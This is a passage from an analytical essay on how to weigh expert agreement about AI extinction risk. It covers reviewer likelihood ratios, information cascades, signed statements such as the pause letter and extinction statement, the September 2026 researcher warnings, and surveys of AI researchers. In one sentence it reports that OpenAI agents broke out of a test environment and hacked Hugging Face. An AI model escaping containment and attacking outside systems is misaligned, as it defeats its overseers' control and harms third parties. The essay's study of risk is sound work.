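### A reviewer who sometimes says no

Barnett also considers a case in which Beth invents an argument and Chad finds it convincing. According to Barnett, how much evidence Chad's agreement adds depends on how likely Chad was to accept a good argument from Beth and how likely he was to accept a bad one.

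Suppose a reader gives an argument a 20% chance of being sound. A reviewer who learned it from its inventor accepts 80% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones. If she accepts this one, the reader's confidence should rise to 33%, because she is twice as likely to accept a sound argument as an unsound one, which moves the odds from 1:4 to 2:4. If she accepted every argument she read, the reader should stay at 20%. Her rejection would be more informative than her acceptance and should lower the reader's confidence to 8%, because she rejects unsound arguments three times as often as sound ones.

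More reviewers like her can take the reader close to certainty, provided that they miss different flaws. But suppose that one unsound argument in five contains a kind of flaw that none of them can see, perhaps because they all had the same training. They accept those arguments as often as sound ones, 80% of the time, and accept 30% of the other unsound arguments. Each reviewer still accepts 40% of unsound arguments overall, so her individual error rates are the same as before. If every reviewer accepts the argument, the reader's confidence should be:

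| Number of reviewers | Reviewers miss different flaws | Reviewers share a blind spot | Reviewers accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 44% | 20% |
| 3 | 67% | 51% | 20% |
| 5 | 89% | 55% | 20% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 56% | 20% |

Like any other shared cause of error, the blind spot limits how much agreement among reviewers can raise confidence. After ten acceptances, an eleventh from a reviewer with the same training would leave the reader's confidence at 56%. An acceptance from a reviewer with different training, who accepts 40% of unsound arguments regardless of their flaw, would raise it to 71%.

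These are probabilities that the argument is sound, and a claim may be true even if one argument for it fails. They also assume that the reader hears from everyone who reviewed the argument. If a thousand such reviewers read an unsound argument, about 400 will accept it. Four hundred acceptances are therefore strong evidence against an argument if a thousand people reviewed it, but strong evidence for it if only 500 did.

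### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Outsiders seldom know how often experts accept bad arguments, so they need other clues. Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, proposes that experts who agree probably have knowledge if that knowledge best explains their agreement. He points out that researchers may instead agree because they share a bias or are fighting a common foe, and gives three conditions under which knowledge is the best explanation.

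One of Miller's conditions is social calibration, which means that the experts share standards of evidence and basic concepts. Without it, they may endorse the same sentence but mean different things. Miller also requires an apparent consilience of evidence, in which different methods seem to lead to the same conclusion. The people who accept that conclusion must also be socially diverse, since a prejudice or financial interest doesn't explain agreement well among people who don't share it.

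Shared standards can also cause shared mistakes, as they do for the people who judge chickens by their strut. Miller's conditions therefore work best together, when experts use common standards to judge evidence from many methods.

An expert who thinks for themselves does not necessarily add evidence. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright 2024) compares ten identical experts who each decide for themselves to someone who checks the same evidence ten times. Wright thinks a group is less likely to accept a false claim when its members can criticise it from different points of view. Discussion may help them do this. Two experts who can each rule out some of the alternatives to a claim may rule out all of them by talking, even though talking makes their opinions less independent.

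In 2020 the philosopher Finnur Dellsén offered a proof that agreement is more reliable among more autonomous experts, other things being equal. Wright shows that the proof depends on assuming that dependent and autonomous experts are equally likely to agree on a true claim, so that any extra agreement among the dependent experts must be on false ones. Without that assumption, dependence can make agreement stronger or weaker evidence. Suppose that two experts each accept 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. If they are independent, both accept 64% of true claims and 16% of false ones, so their joint acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 4. If discussion leads them to accept the same true claims but their mistakes remain unrelated, the ratio rises to 80/16, or 5. If they instead make all the same mistakes but recognise truths independently, it falls to 64/40, or 1.6, which is less than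 the ratio of 2 for one expert alone.

Dellsén argued in 2018 that disagreement among experts can be a reason to trust them where they agree. Experts who just conformed would tend to agree about everything, so open disputes on some questions suggest that experts are not just conforming on the others.

Dissent about the claim itself can have a similar effect. Suppose an argument seems 20% likely to be sound, and ten reviewers assess it. A reader cannot tell whether they all check arguments independently, with the 80% and 40% rates, or all accept everything, and considers the two equally likely. If all ten accept the argument, the reader should be only 22% confident in it, because reviewers who accept everything would also be unanimous. If eight accept it and two reject it, the reader knows that they are checking and should be 88% confident.

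That effect depends on the reader suspecting that some reviewers didn't check the argument independently. A reader who knew that all ten had done so should be more impressed by ten acceptances than by eight. Dissent also doesn't reveal whether the reviewers share a blind spot. If all ten had the one described above, eight acceptances would raise the reader's confidence only to 55%.

### How an information cascade forms

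Careful people can also end up following each other without anyone intending it. Coady draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people rationally ignore their own evidence because of what others have done. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published the best-known model in 1992.

In a simple version, a claim is as likely to be true as false, and people announce in turn whether they accept it. Each person has one piece of private evidence, which points to the right answer 60% of the time. They hear the earlier announcements but not the evidence behind them.

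1. The first person follows her own evidence, so everyone can work out what it was. Suppose that she accepts the claim.
2. If the second person's evidence also favours the claim, he accepts it. If it goes against the claim, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If he accepts, the third person should accept too, even if her own evidence goes against the claim. The first acceptance is enough to cancel her evidence, and the second adds a little more on the same side.
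4. The fourth person knows that the third would have accepted in any case, and so learns nothing from her acceptance. He is in the same position as she was, and he accepts too, as does everyone after him.

Two rejections start a cascade in the other direction. If the first two people disagree, their announcements cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

When the claim is true, the first two people both accept it 48% of the time, both reject it 28% of the time, and disagree the other 24% of the time. The group therefore settles on the right answer 63% of the time. Fewer than one group in a thousand reaches ten people without starting a cascade. The agreement of a million people in a cascade has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, compared with 1.5 for a single person's evidence.

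The followers in this model know how reliable the others are and weigh the announcements against their own evidence, much as Lackey asks. But an outsider could predict the followers' answers from the earlier ones, so by Barnett's test those answers add no evidence.

Cascades are also fragile. Suppose a cascade began with two acceptances, and someone then publishes a piece of contrary evidence no better than what each person has privately. That is enough to make the next person follow her own evidence again.

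### Views that people disclose late

A run of announcements can look like a cascade even when the speakers made up their minds long before. Suppose ten colleagues have each examined a claim and accepted it, but most are afraid to say so alone. One will speak first, another will speak once one person has, a third once two have, and so on, so all ten speak soon after the first does.

If ten colleagues each had independent private evidence that was right 60% of the time, their ten acceptances have a likelihood ratio of about 58, compared with 1.7 for ten people in a cascade. The higher figure assumes that nobody with the opposite view kept quiet. If ten other colleagues had privately rejected the claim, the evidence from the two groups would cancel out. Silence is also hard to interpret. If the second colleague had wanted to hear from two people before speaking, only the first would have spoken,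 even though all ten accepted the claim.

The best way to tell a cascade from people disclosing a view they already held is to find out what they believed before the first announcement. If they were waiting to disclose it, dated notes, private messages or an anonymous survey from that time would show that the view was already common. In a cascade, opinions would have been more divided, and people whose own evidence went against the claim would have changed their minds after hearing others. An anonymous survey taken afterwards is much less useful, because people in a cascade sincerely believe what they say. Timing is also a poor guide, since both processes can produce a burst of statements such as the public warnings about AI in September 2026.

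Early private agreement shows only that people did not follow that particular announcement. They may all have read the same book years before.

### Tests for experts who agree

This work gives outsiders several things to check:

- **Rejections.** Have the experts turned down other arguments for the same conclusion, or from the same source? Better still, how do they respond to arguments with known flaws?
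- **Predictability.** Could someone have predicted their opinions from their teachers, employers or methods, whether or not the claim was true? If so, the number of different teachers or methods may be a better guide than the number of people.
- **Missing critics.** For each serious way the argument could be wrong, does anyone in the group have the training to notice?
- **Meaning.** Would they still agree if they had to spell out the claim and what would count as evidence against it?
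- **Silence.** How many people considered the claim, and what do those who said nothing think?
- **Earlier views.** What did each of them believe, and on what grounds, before the others spoke?

The people on the other side need the same scrutiny. Goldman argues that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other. For example, he says creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them. But members of a minority can also take their views from a single leader or overlook the same things.

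## What do the signed statements and public warnings show?

Most of the names that people cite as evidence of expert concern about AI come from four public statements. The signatories of each endorsed something different, and only one statement mentions extinction.

### What the signatories endorsed

The earliest is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories call on AI companies to "pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Their reasons include propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization". According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers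 Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. The other signatories first heard of it when they were asked to sign. A copy leaked before publication, and somebody maliciously added false names. The institute now counts 31,810 signatures.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, followed on 30 May 2023 with a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed, and staff verified each of them by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning. The center classes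 more than half of the 50 names it displays most prominently as AI scientists and the rest as "other notable figures", among them Bill Gates and a professor of climate science.

Anyone who signed that sentence accepted that AI could conceivably cause extinction and that governments should take the possibility seriously. They did not commit to a probability, a date or a policy. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the sentence also leaves open what the risks are and who should deal with them.

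The Future of Life Institute also organised the third statement, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on 22 October 2025. Signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Superintelligence means AI that can outperform all humans at most mental tasks. Extinction appears only in a note above the statement, at the end of a list that begins with people becoming economically obsolete.

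*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names AI researchers such as Bengio and Hinton among the early signatories, along with five Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the actor Stephen Fry. The institute's list of open letters shows 134,015 signatures, while a copy of the statement's website shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. On either count, most signatories must be members of the public.

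*Pacing the Frontier*, from July 2026, is the only one of the four restricted to people who work at leading AI companies. Its signatories warn of "a real risk" that AI will improve faster than people can learn to understand or control it, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. The text does not name an organiser or explain how employees came to sign.

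The site listed 1,171 signatories in July, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. The number had reached roughly 1,400 by September, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

All four texts leave room for people who think extinction very unlikely:

| Statement | Signatures | Extinction in the signed text? | Who could sign without thinking extinction likely |
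|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | 31,810 | No | Someone worried about misinformation or jobs |
| Statement on AI Risk | Hundreds | Yes | Someone who thinks a 1% risk deserves attention |
| Statement on Superintelligence | 134,015 | No | Someone with religious or economic objections |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | About 1,400 | No | Someone who wants a brake available in case |

Adding the counts together would overstate how many people signed, because many signed more than once. Bengio signed the first three. At least five of the 20 people listed at the top of *Pacing the Frontier* had signed the extinction statement three years earlier: Dario Amodei, Anca Dragan, John Schulman, Dawn Song and Wojciech Zaremba. A second signature shows that the person hasn't changed their mind, but it doesn't add another person's opinion.

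### Why people signed the pause letter

In a course paper, *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of the pause letter's signatories what they had meant by signing. They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory from MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. These early signatories were mostly the experts whose names had given the letter its credibility, since the institute had personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures in the weeks before publication.

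Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, who works on AI and robotics in Johannesburg, said people sign a document like this if they agree with it on average.

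Signatories backed the letter because they wanted AI development to slow down, or wanted regulators and the public to pay attention. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. The signatories' worries included misinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots, job losses, the concentration of power and damage to the environment. A few feared extinction, including James Koppel, who argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

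Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample is small and biased. About three-quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute, and signatories with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves. But the interviews show that some well-known experts will sign a text they mostly disagree with if they like its general direction.

Signatures are much weaker evidence of extinction risk when many experts would sign for other reasons. Suppose experts whose only reason to sign is fear of extinction would sign 60% of the time if the risk is serious and 30% of the time if it isn't. Each signature then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If half of the experts would sign anyway, over jobs or misinformation, the rates become 80% and 65%, and the ratio falls to 1.23. This probably weakens the pause letter as evidence much more than the extinction statement, because it is hard to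 sign a single sentence about extinction while thinking only about jobs.

### How many people declined?

None of the organisers has reported how many people they asked or who refused, so the share who agreed to sign is unknown. The Center for AI Safety said in its press release that "leaders from Meta have not signed", but not whether it had approached them.

To see how much this matters, suppose that 350 experts sign a statement that AI poses a serious risk. As before, each expert who considers it signs with probability 60% if the claim is true and 30% if it is false. A signature then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and a refusal has a ratio of 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. If 400 people considered the statement, there were 350 signatures and 50 refusals, and independent decisions would have a combined ratio of

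2³⁵⁰ × 0.57⁵⁰

This number has 94 digits, and nobody should believe it, because experts in one field share many of their errors. With an error correlation of 0.1, a group of this size is equivalent to about ten independent judges, which gives a more sensible figure. The 400th root of the original number is 1.71, the average factor per decision, and 1.71 to the power of ten is about 214. This is only a rough guide, because the effective number of judges suits estimates better than votes.

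If 10,000 people considered the statement, the same 350 signatures came with 9,650 refusals. The average decision now has a ratio of 0.60, and ten of them have a combined ratio of about 1/174. The signatures have become strong evidence against the claim. For a reader who started at 20%, the results are:

| People who considered the statement | Share who signed | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new confidence |
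|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 87.5% | 214 | 98% |
| 600 | 58% | 5.5 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 0.30 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 3.5% | 0.006 | 0.1% |

With these rates, 350 signatures support the claim only if fewer than about 780 people considered it.

Some people who receive a statement never consider it. If the organisers emailed 10,000 people and 9,600 never opened the message, the first row of the table applies. Experts may also decline to sign for reasons other than doubt about the risk. Some have employers who dislike public statements, some never sign anything, and some think a statement asks for too little. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, complains that the companies' idea of pacing amounts to "don't speed up a lot". Someone who refused to sign because a statement asked for too little would be more worried than many who signed.

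The signing rates are also uncertain. If only 4% of experts would sign when the claim is true and 2% when it is false, 350 signatures from 10,000 people would count slightly in its favour, because 3.5% is closer to 4% than to 2%. Organisers could remove much of the doubt by publishing how many people they contacted, how many replied and how many said no.

Only staff could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, so employment records could provide an upper limit on the number of eligible signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta employ far more than 1,400 people between them, although many have nothing to do with AI. A useful denominator would be the number of research staff who saw the statement, which only the companies or the organisers could supply.

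### What the non-signers think

The true denominator is known for one very small group. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement, and LeCun, who then worked at Meta, did not. At the rates above, and ignoring any correlation between them, the two signatures alone would give a ratio of 4, but counting LeCun as a non-signer lowers it to about 2.3.

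LeCun has explained his view, so we need not guess why he did not sign the statement. Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that LeCun considers any probability of AI doom a wild guess but thinks it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That view conflicts directly with the statement, which sets AI beside nuclear war. His objection is more informative than an unanswered email would be, because he has clearly considered the claim.

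Other critics objected to the choice of risks. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan called the pause letter misleading in the title of their response, which Struckman and Kupiec cite, and accused it of ignoring "the real risks". Their complaint overlaps with what several signatories told Struckman and Kupiec. Vardi and Baeza-Yates signed despite objecting to much of the letter, while others with similar objections did not sign, so whether someone signed is a poor guide to whether they fear extinction.

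### The warnings of September 2026

At first, no organiser collected the next warnings. On Sunday 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a blog post that racing to build AI that improves itself was risky. He favoured voluntary slowdowns and binding rules for every company, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

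Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, when a language model learns from huge amounts of text. In a thread on X, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone this decade. He added that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

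Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what their makers intend), replied to that post. He said Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He later clarified that he considers today's models low risk and fears future systems that improve themselves, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*.

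Other staff soon made similar statements. Samuel Marks, who also leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a thread on X that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and that senior employees tend to be more concerned than junior ones. His colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, described the fear as "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers there and elsewhere believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

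Two OpenAI employees were more guarded. Jason Wolfe did not know what probability he would put on literal extinction, but thought humanity would need luck to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Julie Steele, of the company's safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down. Neither put extinction above 10%, so neither belongs in a count of people who did.

On Wednesday 9 September Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the risk of extinction. The same day Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He wrote that "most people could die" if humans lost control of a superintelligence.

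The last group spoke on 29 September, in videos that the non-profit Palisade Research collected from current and former employees of AI companies. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

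These warnings also don't show what share of experts are worried. Zeteo listed Coxon and eight others because they had publicly warned about AI, and Palisade looked for people who wanted to voice concern. Employees who read Coxon's thread and thought he was exaggerating had little reason to say so in public, particularly if their employer was about to sell shares.

### Which of these views were new?

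Hinton had already given CNN a figure of 10% to 20% on 12 August, four weeks before Coxon resigned, and warned that anyone who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess". When he repeated the lower end of that range in September, readers who already knew his view should not have changed their confidence at all.

Christiano's concern was also old, although his timing had changed. He co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei in 2016, as Chivers (2026) notes in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. In March 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) listed his estimate of the risk as 10–20%. Later that year he gave the estimates shown in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* of a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most humans die because of one.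 Those estimates were not tied to a date. By September 2026 he put the risk over the next three years at 15%.

Christiano doesn't mention Coxon in his statement, though news reports presented him as backing Coxon. He cites Pachocki's post, OpenAI's forecast that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, and recent incidents of AI systems misbehaving. He was announcing a new job and would presumably have written much the same if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic.

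In a November lecture he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes two more figures from the same lecture: something like "a coin flip" if companies build AI as fast as they can, and "maybe 20 percent" that misaligned AI stops people from living normally within a year, which includes collateral damage as well as death. The rise from 4% to 10% in about ten weeks looks like a real change of mind, though he had said in September that he had no model capable of producing stable numbers. If new evidence caused the change, it is more informative than a repeat of his earlier estimate would have been.

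Pachocki and Nanda had both signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, which shows they were already concerned about losing control of AI. But the statement contains no probability, so it can't show that Nanda already held his 10% figure. Hubinger's earlier views are less well documented. He is unlikely to have worked out a ten-year forecast of human extinction in 83 minutes, and his job had long required him to think about the subject, so he was probably disclosing a view he already held. The same may be true of Benton, Steele and Wolfe, but their posts contain no dated evidence of what they thought before.

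Coxon, Marks, Wang and Turner mostly gave another kind of evidence by describing what their colleagues believe. Turner's account is especially useful because he left DeepMind in June, so his observations of colleagues there predate the July letter and Coxon's resignation. Together, these accounts from three companies are good evidence that fear of extinction was already common among people who build AI. But four people describing the same worried researchers don't add four assessments of the danger, so a reader who has already taken those researchers' opinions into account should not count them again.

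On balance, the researchers' statements in September look much more like late disclosure of worries they already had than like an information cascade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes millions of people discovering that AI researchers "routinely debate" the odds of extinction. Coxon's post probably explains why so many researchers spoke that week, but it explains much less well why they were worried, and none of the people above said he had persuaded them.

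They did share a more recent cause of concern. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Marks and Christiano both pointed to recent incidents of misbehaviour, and Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the summer's security failures had made the danger clear. If those incidents raised everyone's estimates of the risk, several experts were reacting to the same evidence, which outsiders can also read about.

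The size of a warning's audience gives no further reason to believe it. Coxon's thread drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to a sharp rise in public anger about data centres by September. He also points out that a message can spread because it keeps appearing, whether or not it is true.

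### The charge of marketing

Some critics think AI companies benefit from warnings about their own products, because a technology that could end the world sounds valuable. In 2023, when people accused the pause letter of feeding hype, the Future of Life Institute replied that capable systems were coming whatever anyone called them. The criticism gained force in 2026 because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In November the signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it raced to build the systems it warned about.

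Coxon had anticipated the accusation, writing in his thread, "This is not a marketing stunt." He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He still owns equity in OpenAI, so he still has a financial interest in the industry, but he accused OpenAI of recklessness too. Drake Thomas, who remained at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked in response whether he and his colleagues would really do so once the share sale had made them rich. The employees in Palisade's videos also insisted that their concern was sincere.

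Coxon's evidence is stronger than Thomas's because Coxon gave something up. A marketing motive lowers the ratio in the same way as the other reasons for signing the pause letter. If half of the people who might warn about extinction would do so for commercial reasons whether or not the risk was serious, a warning that would otherwise have a ratio of 2 has a ratio of only 1.23. Evidence that a particular person had nothing to gain moves the ratio for their warning back towards 2. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence helps in a similar way, since a company would not normally advertise this before a share sale.

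Anthropic's warning to investors deserves less weight. Its prospectus was to include a warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies that sell shares in the United States must disclose the risks they face, and their lawyers have good reason to list remote ones.

The names on *The MisAnthropic Statement* also show that people can distrust Anthropic without doubting the danger. Steven Pinker and Thomas Dietterich signed it, and so did Irving and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years. Soares and Irving evidently think Anthropic exploits a justified fear.

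Sincere people can still be wrong. Newport recalls in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that in 2023 he heard about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was only months away from AI that would improve itself out of control. It did not happen in that time.

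## What do surveys of AI researchers show?

A survey of AI researchers starts from a sampling frame, a list of people whom the organisers chose without knowing their views. The list is usually everyone who published at certain conferences in a certain year. The organisers contact the whole list or a random part of it and calculate the response rate, the share who reply. They also record the answers of people who think there is no risk. The signed statements don't record those answers, and they have no sampling frame or response rate.

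In 2023, 47% of 1,321 researchers surveyed gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or something similar. If they were a random sample of the field, the share in the whole field would probably be within three points of 47%. But a good sample only makes us surer of what researchers believe. It doesn't make their errors independent, and the same evidence may have misled them all.

### The newest surveys

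*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the longest-running survey of its kind. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed researchers who had published at top AI venues. It published the results in September 2026. The subtitle summarizes the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

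The median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054, as Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Respondents in this round had not seen that progress when they answered, so their answers may not reflect what researchers think now.

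*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, AI Impacts had asked researchers which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower pace, 39% a faster one and 27% the current one. Researchers may well have changed their minds since then, particularly after the incidents of summer 2026. But AI Impacts did not offer stopping as an option, and it told respondents to assume that any change of speed would affect every project equally. Part of the difference could also come from who was invited to the newer survey and how many replied. Researchers can also favour slowing down because of concerns about jobs or misinformation,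 as many signatories of the pause letter did.

Some high probabilities in recent studies are for much smaller disasters. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could count. The study also used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and normally see a summary of each other's answers in between. This lets them correct careless mistakes, but makes their final answers less independent than their first ones.

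Interviews can reveal reasons that a questionnaire misses. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Their most common concerns were that power would become concentrated and that progress would speed up out of public view. Academics were more sceptical than staff at the leading companies that automation would lead to explosive growth. Company staff may know more about what the newest systems can do, or people who expect explosive growth may be keener to work at those companies. The interviewees were few and hand-picked, so the result does not show that 80% of the field considers automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks.

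### Four ways of asking about extinction

The 5% figure that newspapers quote comes from the 2023 round. Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues. They reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) replied.

Every respondent answered a general question, in which they assumed that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each also answered one of three direct questions, assigned at random. The first was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The second was how likely this was to happen because people could not control advanced AI. The third was the same as the first but limited to the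 next 100 years.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% | A reader who began at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 38% | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% | 25% |
| The same, through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% | 36% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% | 14% |

The last column is a rough calculation of how much the wording matters. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a careful judge would put the risk above 10%. As with the signatures, suppose that 60% of researchers would answer "at least 10%" if that were true and 30% if it were false, and that the respondents together count as much as ten independent judges. The answers to two of the questions would lower the reader's confidence, and the answers to the other two would raise it.

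Some variation between the answers is reasonable, since the risk of extinction within 100 years cannot be greater than the risk over all time. But loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the researchers who were asked the narrower question gave the higher median. The questions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. Naming a cause probably raised the estimates by making extinction easier to imagine.

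The answer format also seems to affect the estimates. The mean answer to the first direct question was 16.2%, but the mean probability given to an extremely bad outcome was only 9%, even though that question told respondents to assume that machines would surpass human workers. They may have given the worst outcome a lower probability because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes.

Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI would overtake people. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date for the same 50% chance was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this sensitivity to framing among the known weaknesses of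 expert surveys.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that this is why the survey asks about extinction in several ways, and that the median was at least 5% every time. That is a good defence of the 5% figure, but not of the claim that most researchers put the risk at 10% or more, which is true for only one of the four wordings.

### Were researchers worried before the public statements?

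AI Impacts and its collaborators first ran the survey in 2016, with 352 respondents, and again in 2022, with 738. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% both times, as it was in 2023. Early anonymous answers like these help distinguish an information cascade from the late disclosure of views people already held. The 2016 survey came before all four public statements and six years before ChatGPT, so neither can have caused that year's median of 5%.

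Researchers became less pessimistic on average between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though OpenAI launched ChatGPT and the pause letter and the extinction statement came out in that time. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%. Over the same period, the date by which they gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, so expecting AI sooner evidently did not lead researchers as a group to expect worse results from it.

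The two rounds are not perfectly comparable. The 2022 round covered only two venues, and 27% of those who started it did not finish, compared with 5% in 2023. However, the 2023 respondents who had published at those two venues held much the same opinions as the other respondents.

Other surveys of similar people have produced lower figures. Grace and colleagues report that in a 2019 survey of 524 researchers, which used the same five outcomes, the median for the worst one was 2%. In a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed.

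### Does 5% mean 5%?

People who rarely work with small probabilities may write 5% when they mean "very unlikely". The best evidence for this comes from a 2023 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked members of the public about the risk of extinction from AI. Estimates were almost a million times lower when the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X".

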